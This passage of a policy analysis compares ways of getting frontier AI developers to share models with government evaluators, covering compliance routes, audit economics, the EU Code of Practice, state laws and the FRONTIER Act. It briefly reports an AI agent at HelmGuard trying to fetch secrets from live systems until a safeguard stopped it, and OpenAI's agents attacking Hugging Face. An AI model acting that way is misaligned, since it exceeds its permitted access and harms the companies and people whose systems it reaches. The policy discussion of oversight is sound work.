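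Reporting rules can partly fill this gap. The AI Act requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the compute threshold, or of learning that it will, so the AI Office should at least know which large models exist. Compulsory incident reports would let it learn when something has gone wrong, but near misses often give earlier warning. Miller describes an AI agent at his company, HelmGuard, that tried to fetch secrets from the company's live systems before a safeguard stopped it. The British bill would not require a company to report such a near miss.

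The Commons committee wants developers to report near misses as well as incidents, and whistleblowers to have protected channels. Former employees told the committee that contracts and financial penalties discourage people from raising concerns. Staff may be the only source of information about a model that no customer has seen, so an inspection power would work much better if staff could safely tell the regulator where to look.

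Inspections may also come too late, because a regulator that waits for a cause for concern will often act after a launch, when the weights may already be public. The AI Office can go straight to an evaluation if it suspects a systemic risk, but if it starts by checking compliance, it must request documents, wait for the answers and find them inadequate before it can demand the model.

Mandatory testing before release also gives evaluators regular practice on each new generation of models, while a regulator that sees models only after accidents would soon fall behind. A law could require the regulator to inspect a minimum number of models each year and choose some of them at random. That would keep its testers up to date and make it harder for a minister to spare a favoured company by never asking to see its models.

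## How sharing can count as compliance

Under a compliance route, a developer must prove that it meets a requirement, and giving the government evaluator access to its model is one of several accepted ways to do so. Testing duties and inspection powers instead make government access mandatory.

### From requirement to choice

The law first sets a requirement. For example, before releasing a covered model, a developer might have to show that an independent evaluator has assessed its severe risks. The law, or a regulator acting under it, then lists the acceptable forms of proof. These might include an audit by an accredited private firm, an assessment by another country's government evaluator, or a specified amount of access for the domestic government evaluator. The developer chooses one and tells the regulator, which checks that the proof is complete. A developer that provides none of them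 breaks the law and risks a penalty.

When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without sharing it with UK AISI, it did not have to give the British government anything instead. Under a compliance route that covered the model, UK AISI still couldn't have demanded it, but Anthropic would have needed an audit or some other accepted proof of compliance if it chose not to share.

The idea is part of a wider approach to frontier AI. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, recommends that, because companies hold most of the expertise, the law let them design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims. Counting model sharing as compliance gives the government a way to gather some of that evidence itself.

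Drafters need to separate a requirement to have a model assessed from a requirement to keep its risks low. Sharing a model can prove that an assessment took place, but the evaluator may conclude that the model is dangerous. If sharing satisfied both requirements, a developer could share a model, be told it is dangerous and still comply with the law. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warns that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when the government's safety assessment differs from the company's. Counting sharing as compliance leaves the same gap unless the law separately requires developers to act on what testers find.

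### Four legal forms

Sharing can carry more or less legal weight. In the weakest form, the regulator counts it as evidence towards compliance, but the developer must still prove the rest of its case. The state gives up almost nothing, since the regulator can still find the developer in breach. The developer's reward is also small, because its lawyers can't know in advance how much other work a month of government testing will save.

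A presumption of conformity shifts the burden of proof to the regulator. The regulator must treat a developer that shares its model as meeting the requirement unless the regulator can show otherwise, much as EU product law treats manufacturers that follow certain technical standards. If the regulator has doubts, it must use its own staff time to prove them. But it can still enforce the requirement. If testers later discovered that the developer had given them a weaker model than the one it sold, the regulator could use that to overturn the presumption.

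Under full deemed compliance, a developer that gives the specified access has met the requirement, and the regulator can't reopen the question even if the testers missed something serious. The state gives up little if the law only requires an assessment, because the regulator can easily check whether one took place. It gives up more if the law requires the developer to keep risks low, because it can no longer act on a risk discovered later. The state can limit this loss by confining the protection to one model version for a fixed period and withdrawing it from developers that mislead the testers.

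The last form protects developers from liability or from another law. This is the most serious concession because it gives up other people's rights. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that federal law generally barred patients from suing under state law over the safety of a medical device that the FDA had approved after its full review. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, the court let a patient sue over an approved drug. Congress had written no such bar for drugs. An AI law with a liability shield could leave the victims of a cyberattack unable to sue the developer because a government agency had tested the model. Protection from another law can also weaken other regulators, for instance if developers that shared with CAISI became exempt from state safety rules.

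Developers have more reason to share their models when the reward is greater, but today's tests can't show that a model is safe. It is therefore hard to justify letting sharing count for more than deemed compliance with the duty to have a model assessed and, at most, a presumption that the developer has met its other duties.

### A model of the developer's choice

A simple model helps to compare the compliance route with the other arrangements. It is original to this comparison, and its numbers are invented.

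Let *s* be the net cost to a developer of sharing a model. The costs include engineers' time, any delay, and the risk of leaks or embarrassing findings. The benefits include free testing by experts with access to secret intelligence. Delmas and Terlaak's *A Framework for Analyzing Environmental Voluntary Agreements* lists other benefits that companies seek from cooperating with regulators, such as a lighter regulatory burden, gaining new skills before their competitors, and a better reputation with customers. If the benefits exceed the costs, *s* is negative.

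Let *a* be the cost of the next accepted proof, meaning the cheapest one other than sharing. *F* is the penalty for breaking the law, *p* is the chance of incurring it, and *w* is the loss from leaving the market. The developer chooses whatever costs it least, so:

- A voluntary agreement holds if *s* is at most 0.
- A duty to share holds if *s* is at most the smaller of *pF* and *w*.
- A compliance route leads to sharing if *s* is at most the smallest of *a*, *pF* and *w*.

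Suppose the next accepted proof costs $6 million and leaving the market would cost $20 million. The penalty is $50 million and the developer has a one-in-five chance of incurring it, so *pF* is $10 million.

| Net cost of sharing | Voluntary agreement | Duty to share | Compliance route |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 million | Declines | Shares | Shares |
| $7 million | Declines | Shares | Buys the other proof for $6 million |
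| $12 million | Declines | Breaks the law and expects to lose $10 million | Buys the other proof for $6 million |

At $12 million, neither the duty nor the compliance route gets the developer to share its model. Under the duty, the developer breaks the law and the government may collect a fine, while the compliance route at least gives the government an audit.

The middle row shows the main weakness of the compliance route: the developer will share only if sharing costs no more than the cheapest other way to comply. Larger fines would not change this. Doubling *pF* to $20 million would make the duty strong enough to secure sharing even if sharing cost $12 million, but under the compliance route the developer would still buy the audit when sharing costs $7 million. To get the developer to share, the government would have to raise the cost of the audit to at least $7 million or cut the cost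 of sharing to $6 million or less.

The legal form of sharing also affects the developer's choice. If sharing counted only as evidence and replaced half of the $6 million audit, it would save the developer $3 million. Even a developer for whom sharing costs $4 million would then choose the full audit.

An audit may actually cost much less than $6 million. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies and gives very uncertain estimates of their cost. The lightest might cost $300,000–$600,000 and the next about $1 million or more. The two most demanding levels could cost several million dollars a year, but the paper describes the third as at least very difficult today and the fourth as infeasible. These figures exclude the developer's staff time and the discomfort of opening its records, so *a* is higher than the auditor's bill. Even so, a lightly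 audited developer would probably share only if sharing cost it very little.

An audit could add almost no cost if the developer already needed one for another purpose. The companies that signed the White House Accord agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026. If a regulator accepted those auditors' reports as compliance, the government would get little more access than it would under a voluntary agreement.

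The $50 million penalty is plausible by comparison. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes a federal draft with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, so a violation lasting 50 days could lead to $50 million in fines.

The model also gives a rough measure of how durable sharing would be. A developer whose sharing cost is $2 million would keep using the compliance route until that cost rose by more than $4 million, and would obey the duty until it rose by more than $8 million. A new rivalry or a bad relationship with the testers might raise the cost by that much. But if the developer's home government ordered it not to share, sharing would be illegal, and no reduction in paperwork would make up for that.

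The model simplifies in several ways. It treats sharing as all or nothing, though a developer can reduce its costs by showing the evaluator less. It assumes that developers know their chance of being fined, and it leaves out how developers and testers might build or lose trust over repeated launches. It also counts an audit and a government test as equally good proof.

The most troubling omission is that *s*, the cost of sharing, is probably higher for more dangerous models. A developer that expects bad test results has more to lose by sharing its model. If sharing costs a careful developer $2 million and a careless one $9 million, the careful developer will go to the government and the careless one to a private auditor. The government evaluator could therefore test most new models and still miss the most dangerous one.

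### Agreements in the shadow of a law

*Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Segerson and Miceli, 1998) examines similar choices in environmental policy, where companies make agreements with regulators because they fear legislation. A 1997 working paper by Segerson and Miceli first considers a single company. If it doesn't reach an agreement with the regulator, the legislature may impose a law, so the company compares the cost of the agreement with the expected cost of the law. If a law would cost it $10 million and had a 30% chance of passing, it would accept an agreement that cost up to $3 million.

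In this model, some agreement always benefits both sides, but how much pollution the company cuts depends on how likely the law is. When the law is more likely, the agreement is generally better. If the threat of legislation is strong enough, the agreement can achieve the ideal amount of pollution control, though this is not guaranteed. With several companies, an agreement is less likely because each may free-ride, hoping that the others will do enough to prevent legislation.

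By this logic, British ministers weakened UK AISI's position when they put off their AI bill. But the institute's access had improved by spring 2026, so developers must have had other reasons to cooperate, such as useful test results. The theory explains why companies accept agreements they would otherwise refuse, but it doesn't rule out that some would cooperate anyway.

With a compliance route, developers share models to meet a current requirement rather than out of fear of a future law, so they no longer have to guess how Parliament or Congress will vote. It also prevents free-riding, because each developer must provide its own proof and can't rely on its rivals' cooperation.

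On enforcement, John Braithwaite similarly argues in *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy* that regulators can "speak softly when they carry big sticks", provided they also have a range of smaller ones. Ayres and Braithwaite developed this idea into the enforcement pyramid in *Responsive Regulation*. A regulator starts with persuasion at the wide base, moves up through increasingly severe sanctions if a company resists, and moves back down when the company cooperates. In *Responsive Regulation and Taxation*, Valerie Braithwaite (2007) explains that taxpayers who know coercion is available will generally respond to persuasion and education.

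In an AI law, sharing could sit at the bottom of the pyramid. If a developer declined to share, the regulator would ask for a demanding private audit. If the audit was inadequate, it could order an inspection, then impose a fine, and finally suspend the model. The Commerce Department had no such steps in June 2026, when it restricted foreign access to Anthropic's models with 90 minutes' notice. An official who has only drastic sanctions may hesitate to use them over an ordinary refusal to share, and developers can rely on that hesitation.

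One limit of this approach is that the regulator must deal with the same company repeatedly, so that it can respond to the company's last move. Frontier developers release models often enough for that, but publishing a dangerous model's weights can't be undone, so the regulator can't start gently even if it is a first offence. Critics have also questioned how escalation works in practice. *Consequences of Tit‐for‐Tat Enforcement*, which calls the pyramid arguably the most influential recent model of enforcement, examines whether harsher enforcement affects people's moral support for the law.

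John Braithwaite's web page *Responsive Regulation* cites a 2016 review by Natalie Schell-Busey and colleagues as evidence that the approach works. The review, which covered research on deterring corporate crime, found the most consistent benefits where authorities combined several methods, such as inspections and education, but it also found much of the research weak. This supports having both soft and hard measures, but does not show that regulators must use them in the pyramid's order.

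### What voluntary programmes achieved

American environmental regulators have tried cooperation on a large scale. Mazurek, in *Government-Sponsored Voluntary Programs for Firms*, counted 42 federal voluntary initiatives that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and industry associations had developed since 1988. By 1998, more than 7,000 companies and other organisations were taking part. The programs clearly attracted participants, but these figures don't show whether they reduced pollution.

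The most closely studied programme is 33/50, which began in 1991. The EPA asked companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995. They reached the 50% goal a year early. However, some of the cuts came before the programme, and companies outside it also cut their emissions.

Researchers who tried to isolate the programme's effect disagreed. Innes and Sam (2008) found that participation reduced pollution. Gamper-Rabindran (2006) found that it did not in several industries, including chemicals, once she excluded two ozone-depleting substances that the law was already phasing out. A programme's totals can therefore overstate its effect by including what companies would have done anyway or what another law required. The number of models shared with an AI evaluator could overstate the effect of a sharing programme in the same way.

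The EPA described 33/50 as "enforcement neutral", promising that companies would get neither extra scrutiny for staying out nor relief for joining. Innes and Sam nevertheless found evidence that participants received fewer inspections, and that companies joined partly because they expected this. This supports the idea behind a compliance route, because companies responded to a regulatory reward that officials had said did not exist. But an unofficial reward is hard to rely on and easy to abuse, which is a reason to write the reward into law.

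The EPA later made the rewards explicit in its Performance Track programme, which let members report less often and gave them more flexible air permits and faster reviews of some water permits. But the agency granted this relief without making sure that members kept their commitments to improve. Its inspector general reported in 2007 that only two of 30 members in a sample had met all of theirs. The EPA ended the programme in 2009.

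Workplace safety offers a closer comparison. In 1993 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) gave 200 Maine employers with many injury claims a choice between setting up a safety programme and facing intensive inspection. Nearly all chose the programme. Two years later, the Clinton administration reported that almost six in ten had reduced their injury rates. This is encouraging, but the evidence is weak because there was no comparison group and unusually bad injury records tend to improve by chance.

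When OSHA tried to extend the scheme nationally, it told about 12,500 workplaces that joining would cut their chance of inspection by 70–90%. A federal appeals court struck down the plan in 1999, holding that the offer was in practice a binding rule that OSHA should have published for comment first. An American agency that creates a compliance route through pressure alone could lose it in court for the same reason.

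Excusing companies from inspection also gives up the safety benefits of inspecting them. In 2012, David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson found that random safety inspections in California reduced injuries by 9.4%, with no detectable loss of jobs. Legislators should therefore be careful about exempting a developer from inspection for sharing one model.

Jodi Short and Toffel examined American industrial sites that had promised to police their own compliance with air pollution law between 1993 and 2003. The sites were more likely to keep the promise if regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and if they had made it without an explicit threat of sanctions. Sites with poor records were less likely to follow through. These findings fit a compliance route backed by regular inspection better than one in which officials threaten individual companies until they share. They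 also suggest that the developers with the worst safety records need stronger enforcement.

None of these programmes dealt with a technology that changed every few months, or with companies as few and powerful as frontier developers. Their results are a guide to how companies respond to rewards and scrutiny, but they can't predict how many developers would share their models.

### Scarce testers and willing developers

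An alternative way to comply is useful when an evaluator can't test every model. In the earlier example, five teams could supply 65 team-weeks a quarter, but testing twelve models took 72. If developers sent three of the twelve to private auditors, the other nine would need only 54. Developers could also prove compliance another way when no government team was available, so the government would not have to either allow the release of an untested model or block it indefinitely.

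The Tony Blair Institute similarly argued in 2024 that UK AISI should not conduct every evaluation itself, and that a market of independent assessors might do much of the work. But developers would decide which models went to whom, and the government evaluator might get only the harmless ones. The law could let the government evaluator select a few models each quarter that developers would have to share with it to comply. Letting developers choose sharing as a way to comply therefore works best when the government can also require it for some models.

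Giving developers a choice can also help preserve cooperation. An engineer whose company decided to share may be more forthcoming than one whose company lost an argument with a regulator. This benefit would disappear if the other ways to prove compliance were so expensive that developers had no real choice. Making those alternatives more expensive would therefore secure access more effectively, but it would also make sharing feel more like a duty.

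### Keeping the other proofs honest

Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, studied seven American security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. They warn that opt-in schemes may need weaker requirements, because strict ones discourage companies from joining. A compliance route has less of this problem because developers can't opt out of the underlying requirement. Instead, the pressure to weaken standards falls on the list of accepted proofs, as developers lobby for cheap options and auditors compete to provide them.

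The remedy is to set a minimum standard for every proof on the list. In the lightest audits described in *Frontier AI Auditing*, auditors take most of a company's statements at face value and can't detect deliberate concealment. At the next level, they gather direct evidence over several months and can catch a company that reports only its favourable results. The paper recommends the lightest level as a minimum for frontier AI in general, and the next as a near-term goal for the most advanced systems. A law that accepts private audits as a substitute for government testing should probably require at least the second level.

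Someone must also check the auditors. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that UK AISI could help set requirements for assurance firms working in sensitive areas, and that the UK Accreditation Service could certify firms that meet them. Accreditation alone would still let developers choose their own auditors, a practice the Federation of American Scientists objects to.

In a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan studied factories that had to undergo pollution audits. Normally, each factory hired its own auditor, and the auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For some of the factories, the researchers had auditors assigned at random, paid from a central fund and checked by repeat measurements. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories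 then reduced their pollution. An AI regulator could assign auditors in the same way, but there are so few qualified firms that it might struggle to find one with no ties to the developer.

Private auditors also lack the intelligence that government testers can build into some of their tests. For those tests, the law should make sharing the only way to comply.

The Tony Blair Institute recommends that Britain not repeat public-safety tests that certain partner countries have already done, which would save money and reduce the number of governments holding sensitive information. But an American developer could then satisfy British law with a CAISI test and never share its model with UK AISI. To prevent this, Britain could require that UK AISI receive the full results of any foreign test it accepts and be able to do further testing of its own.

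### Preventing a government seal of approval

A developer that has met a legal requirement by sharing its model will be tempted to advertise that it did so. Customers may hear that the government tested the model and assume that it passed. The risk of this misunderstanding is greater than under a voluntary agreement, because sharing is enough to comply with the law.

The law can state that access proves only that an assessment took place, and forbid developers from presenting access as an endorsement. The evaluator should also publish what it did not test. These measures won't prevent every misunderstanding, especially if most of the report is secret. The regulator could at least publish a short standard notice for each model, naming the version and the kinds of risk that testers examined.

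The legal credit should also expire. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes "live certification", which would tie a certificate to a particular model version, set of safeguards and form of deployment, and downgrade it if any of these changed significantly. Deciding which changes are significant is difficult, as it is with a testing duty.

### Keeping the evaluator strict

Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that private auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so the companies will keep working with them, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. An expert panel convened by Governor Gavin Newsom recommended that California license auditors, revoke the licences of those that lose their independence, and consider assigning auditors to developers.

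A government evaluator doesn't need developers' fees, but to stay relevant it needs their models. Under a compliance route, it would compete with private auditors for them. If it published harsh reports, developers might take their next models to an auditor instead, and its managers would have to explain to ministers why so few companies still submitted models.

The law can reduce this pressure by giving developers the same credit for sharing a model regardless of what the testers find, so that a lenient report has no extra legal value. It can also fund the evaluator independently of how many models it attracts, and leave any decision about a dangerous result to a separate regulator, as the British committee proposes. Developers would still worry about bad publicity and how the regulator might respond. The private auditors on the list should therefore have to report serious findings to the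 same regulator, so that a developer can't avoid the consequences of a bad result by choosing a different tester.

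## Compliance routes in existing rules and proposals

The European Union has the clearest compliance route now in force for frontier AI. Developers can show that they meet the AI Act by following a voluntary code. A test by a government evaluator can probably count towards that, but so can a private one. American state laws mainly require published safety policies or private audits. The leading House bill would exempt developers from some state rules whether or not they shared a model with the government.

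### The EU's Code of Practice

Article 55 of the AI Act sets out the underlying duties for models with systemic risk. The Act lets developers do the required evaluations themselves and gives little detail on how. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of frontier AI rules, explains that EU legislators left the details to a code of practice because generative AI was so new.

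The Commission published that code in July 2025. The experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter call it a voluntary tool for complying with the Act, in a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*. Developers that sign the chapter accept more outside scrutiny than the Act requires. They must have qualified independent evaluators test a new model, in addition to testing it themselves.

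Those evaluators need relevant technical expertise and must follow strict security and confidentiality rules, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), METR's guide for developers' staff, says evaluators should get, where appropriate and compatible with security, a version of the model with few or no safeguards, the model's written reasoning, some of its internal signals, and information about its training data and earlier test results. The code recommends at least 20 business days of access before release, about a week more than METR had with OpenAI's o3 in 2025.

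A signatory doesn't need outside tests for a model that is similarly safe to, or safer than, an existing one whose risks are acceptable. It is also excused if it can't find qualified evaluators after reasonable efforts. Both exceptions leave room for judgement. Few organisations can test frontier models, so a developer could plausibly say it found no qualified evaluator, but it would struggle to say so if UK AISI or CAISI had offered to test the model.

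A government body probably qualifies as an independent evaluator, since UK AISI and CAISI should be able to meet the conditions on expertise, security and confidentiality. EU law could therefore give an American developer a reason to share its models with UK AISI. The AI Office is less certain to qualify, because it also regulates the companies it would evaluate.

The first draft of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, from November 2024, called for independent testing before deployment "such as by the AI Office and appropriate third-party evaluators", according to The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large-scale models in first draft*. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had 16 commitments for models with systemic risk, including one on independent external assessors. The final provision refers only to qualified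 independent evaluators.

The final provision was still contentious. Companies complained that it went beyond the AI Act, according to CSIS. Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who chaired the drafting group on technical risk mitigation, insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework". The exceptions gave the industry part of what it wanted.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had signed the safety chapter by January 2026, but Meta had declined. A developer that doesn't sign must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means, for instance by comparing its own measures with the code's and explaining any gaps. In guidelines that Kodama and Chen quote, the Commission warns that these developers may get more requests for information and model access, because the AI Office will know less about how they comply.

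Signing therefore gives a developer an easier way to prove compliance and probably fewer inspections. The Act also requires the Commission to consider commitments under the code when it sets a fine. The Act reserves the presumption of conformity for developers that follow official European standards, so signing does not create one. The code is closest to the weakest legal form described earlier, in which the developer's actions count as evidence.

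This reward can work against government access. A developer that signs and hires a private evaluator may have less contact with the AI Office's testers than one that refuses to sign. The office receives a written report on each signatory's model, but it would have to use its inspection powers to run its own tests. Relying on these reports may be a sensible use of a small staff if the private tests are good, but it does little to keep government testers familiar with the newest models.

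### OpenAI's letter to Governor Newsom

OpenAI proposed a much stronger reward for working with government in August 2025, while California's legislature was considering SB 53. The company's chief global affairs officer wrote to Governor Newsom in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), asking the state to treat frontier developers as compliant with its requirements if they signed a framework such as the EU code or entered a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency. OpenAI (2025) gave CAISI as an example of such an agency in its accompanying post.

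The letter made two main arguments. The first was that developers should not have to satisfy overlapping state, federal and European rules. The second was that a state that cares about safety should encourage developers to work with federal bodies, which can run tests that "a state simply cannot do", including those that require sensitive information and national security expertise. The second argument is sound because California has no equivalent of CAISI, and a legal reward could have made developers less willing to leave their CAISI agreements.

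But OpenAI's proposal would have rewarded developers for signing an agreement rather than for sharing models. It didn't say how many models a developer must submit, how early, or with which safeguards removed, so a developer could have signed, shared a single model and remained compliant. It could also have stopped working with CAISI and relied on having signed the EU code. OpenAI had already agreed to work with CAISI and announced that it would sign the code, so it would have qualified without doing anything new.

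The exemption was also too broad because it would have excused a developer that agreed to CAISI tests from all of California's frontier rules, including protections that the tests don't replace. A test can show whether a model could help someone plan a cyberattack, but it doesn't alert California to an accident at the company or protect an employee who reports one. *The Safe Harbor Trap*, a newsletter essay by nomadsvagabonds, called the proposal "a sophisticated attempt at regulatory arbitrage", meaning that OpenAI was trying to choose the rules that suited it best.

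California did not adopt the idea, and by August 2026 OpenAI's position had changed. According to Alex Goryachev (2026), the company asked state lawmakers to strengthen SB 53 with tighter cybersecurity rules and monitoring of models during training and testing. It cited its own agents' attack on Hugging Face as evidence that voluntary self-policing had not been enough.

### What California and Illinois require

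SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks, work with outside parties and protect their model weights. A company that breaks its published commitments can be fined up to $1 million per violation. Companies therefore demonstrate compliance mostly through their own documents and conduct.

California's law requires a developer to disclose whether it used an outside evaluator, but doesn't require it to use one. In July 2025, legislators added a requirement to hire one, but they removed it before passing the bill, according to CSIS. New York's legislature made a similar change to its RAISE Act. A developer that shares a model with CAISI can mention this in its California disclosures, but the law doesn't reduce its obligations in return.

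SB 53 contains a small compliance route. The state's Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are substantially equivalent to California's, or stricter. A developer that tells the office it intends to follow the designated federal standard meets the state's incident-reporting duty for as long as it follows that standard. If it breaches the federal standard, it also breaches state law.

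The clause covers only incident reporting. California normally gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A federal standard could replace those deadlines, but the developer would still have to publish its framework, follow it and protect whistleblowers. An agreement to let CAISI test models would not qualify, because it isn't a standard for reporting incidents.

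Two other California bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, dealt more directly with outside assessment. SB 813 began in 2025 as a plan to let state-approved private bodies certify AI models. Certification would have given a developer a defence in some lawsuits over injuries or property damage. This would have been a valuable reward, but victims could have lost their claims, as is usual with liability shields.

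Newsom signed AB 1405 in September 2026. Its 2025 text required AI auditors to enrol with the state and avoid conflicts of interest, but gave developers no legal benefit for hiring one. Enrolment could still make a future compliance route more reliable, since a regulator would know who the auditors were. Neither bill, in its 2025 form, rewarded a developer for sharing a model with a government evaluator.

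Illinois went further than California by making outside assessment compulsory. SB 315 requires covered developers to undergo an annual audit, which a private auditor can carry out. A developer gains nothing from the audit beyond complying with the law, and it can comply without contacting CAISI. Michigan's H.B. 4668 would also require outside evaluation, but CSIS thinks legislators may remove that requirement, as California's did.

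The Illinois audit is stronger than California's disclosure rule because a developer can't comply by admitting that nobody checked its work. But it may be poor preparation for sharing models with the government, because once a company has paid for a compulsory private audit, a CAISI test is extra work unless the law lets the test replace part of the audit. Since the audit covers company practices and the test covers a model's capabilities, a law could reasonably accept one in place of the other only where they overlap.

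### Audits in return for relief from state law

Federal politicians have tried several times to free AI companies from state rules. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. The moratorium would have given developers relief without requiring them to undergo testing or audits.

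The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan House draft from June 2026, offered a more balanced exchange. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that it would have overridden state laws for three years. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that the overridden laws could have included the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois. In return, developers with annual revenue above $500 million would have had to publish safety frameworks and submit to private audits.

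The draft would also have written CAISI into law and made it responsible for evaluating AI systems. A statute would have protected the centre's existence better than an executive decision can. CAISI would have licensed the private auditors and received their reports, according to Cybersecurity Dive. However, the relief from state law didn't depend on whether a developer gave CAISI a model to test.

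A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called overriding state laws a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

#### The FRONTIER Act

In July the sponsors turned the draft's core into the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which sets duties by the developer's size. A developer counts as large if it has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. Large developers must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they follow their own safety frameworks. The auditor's fee cannot depend on the result, and neither party can have a financial interest in the other.

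A very large developer, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, must also retain a licensed private verifier. The verifier must judge whether the developer's safeguards are adequate, which the bill defines as making a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. The assessment covers internal use of models as well as public releases. The verifier must send its report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, at least every six months, so the developer can't suppress an unfavorable report.

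Commerce could order an extra assessment at any time, for example after an accident or a major change to a model, and could demand the verifier's full report and supporting materials. But the bill gives government evaluators no right to test the model itself. A developer that shared a model with CAISI could report this publicly, but would still need its private auditor and, if the developer was very large, its verifier.

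Developers would also get relief from state law whether or not they share their models. States could not impose new substantive obligations on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risks, outside assessment of those risks, or incident reporting. This would protect anyone who builds or owns an AI model, including developers too small for the federal audit rules. A company would keep this protection even if it broke the federal rules, although it could be fined up to $1 million a day for each violation.

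The exchange in the bill is a political bargain between Congress and the industry. Developers as a group would accept audits and get fewer state rules, but an individual company would gain no extra relief by cooperating. The bill would also prevent states from requiring developers to give outside assessors access to models or weights for checks on catastrophic risk, which would make it hard for California to create its own compliance route later.

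The bill's liability shield protects the verifiers. If a model they had assessed were involved in a catastrophe, they could be sued only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious physical injury. This might attract cautious firms to a new and risky business, but it also weakens one reason for them to be careful. The main check on them would be Commerce's power to revoke their licence if a model they had approved turned out not to be safe enough.

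#### The sponsors and their critics

Sponsors of the FRONTIER Act say it gives developers clear rules while protecting the public. In Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), Scott Peters, a Democratic co-sponsor, calls the bill an alternative to "a fifty-state patchwork". Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, likes its flexibility because licensed verifiers could update their methods as models change, whereas Congress would have to amend a law that specified the tests. Fathom, which campaigns for independent verification of AI, hopes the bill will create a competitive market for it.

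The industry also argues that state rules are costly. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. It estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through tax revenue from faster AI adoption. That estimate depends on the group's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. It also covers AI laws in general, so it is of little use for estimating the cost of a few rules for frontier developers.

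ARI objects that Congress could remove state protections without replacing them with anything as strong. It says a federal law should override state rules only if it sets enforceable safety standards and requires substantive testing, and then only in the narrow area it covers. ARI also says that complying with the federal law should not give a company immunity, a safe harbour or even a presumption against liability under other state laws.

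Lori Trahan's rewrite of the bill would leave stricter state laws in place. This addresses the fear that a weak federal standard would replace strong state ones, but it also removes much of the benefit to industry, because developers would still have to follow the strictest state's rules as well as the federal ones. The November election made a broad override of state laws even less likely, since Democrats also took full control of six more state governments, as Lau and colleagues report.

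#### Other federal plans

The Senate draft that Stan describes also pairs relief from state law with new federal duties. Maria Cantwell's October framework would require more access without offering developers that relief in return. According to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*, government and independent experts would test models continuously, and developers would have to give them the access they need to assess risks. The Cato Institute's *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* criticizes her plan for not addressing the patchwork of state rules.

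The leading developers have also published blueprints. OpenAI's calls for compulsory CAISI tests and Anthropic's for private evaluators, but neither would let a developer choose between CAISI tests and private evaluators as equally good ways to comply. OpenAI's blueprint would do far more for government access than its letter to Newsom, because the blueprint would require a test of each covered model and the letter asked only for an agreement.

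### Which rules reward sharing

| Rule or proposal | Requirement | Accepted proof | Would sharing with a government evaluator count? | What the developer gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Assess and reduce systemic risks | Following the code, or other adequate means | Probably, as an outside evaluation | Easier proof and probably fewer inspections |
| SB 53, safety framework | Publish and follow a framework | The company's own documents and conduct | No | Avoids fines |
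| SB 53, federal clause | Report serious incidents | State reporting, or a designated federal standard | No | Can follow one reporting standard |
| Illinois SB 315 | Undergo an annual audit | A private audit is enough | Not needed | Complies with the law |
| OpenAI's 2025 letter | State frontier AI rules | Signing the EU code or a federal agreement | Yes, but signing an agreement would be enough | Compliance with all those rules |
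| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Audits and, for the largest developers, licensed verification | Private auditors and verifiers | No | Relief from some state rules, even without compliance |

The EU code is the only rule in force that gives a developer a legal reason to use a government evaluator. The reason is modest, because a developer gets the same credit for using a private one. Some signatories might have shared their models with UK AISI even without the code.

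OpenAI's letter is the only proposal here that would have offered a large reward specifically for working with a government evaluator. Its weaknesses were in the drafting, and California's incident-reporting clause shows how to avoid most of them. That clause requires the federal standard to match the state's and the developer to follow it, and the credit covers only the duty that the standard replaces. California could use the same design for outside evaluation if it first made such evaluation compulsory, as Illinois has done with audits. It would then accept a CAISI test only if the centre had received the right version of the model and enough time to examine it.

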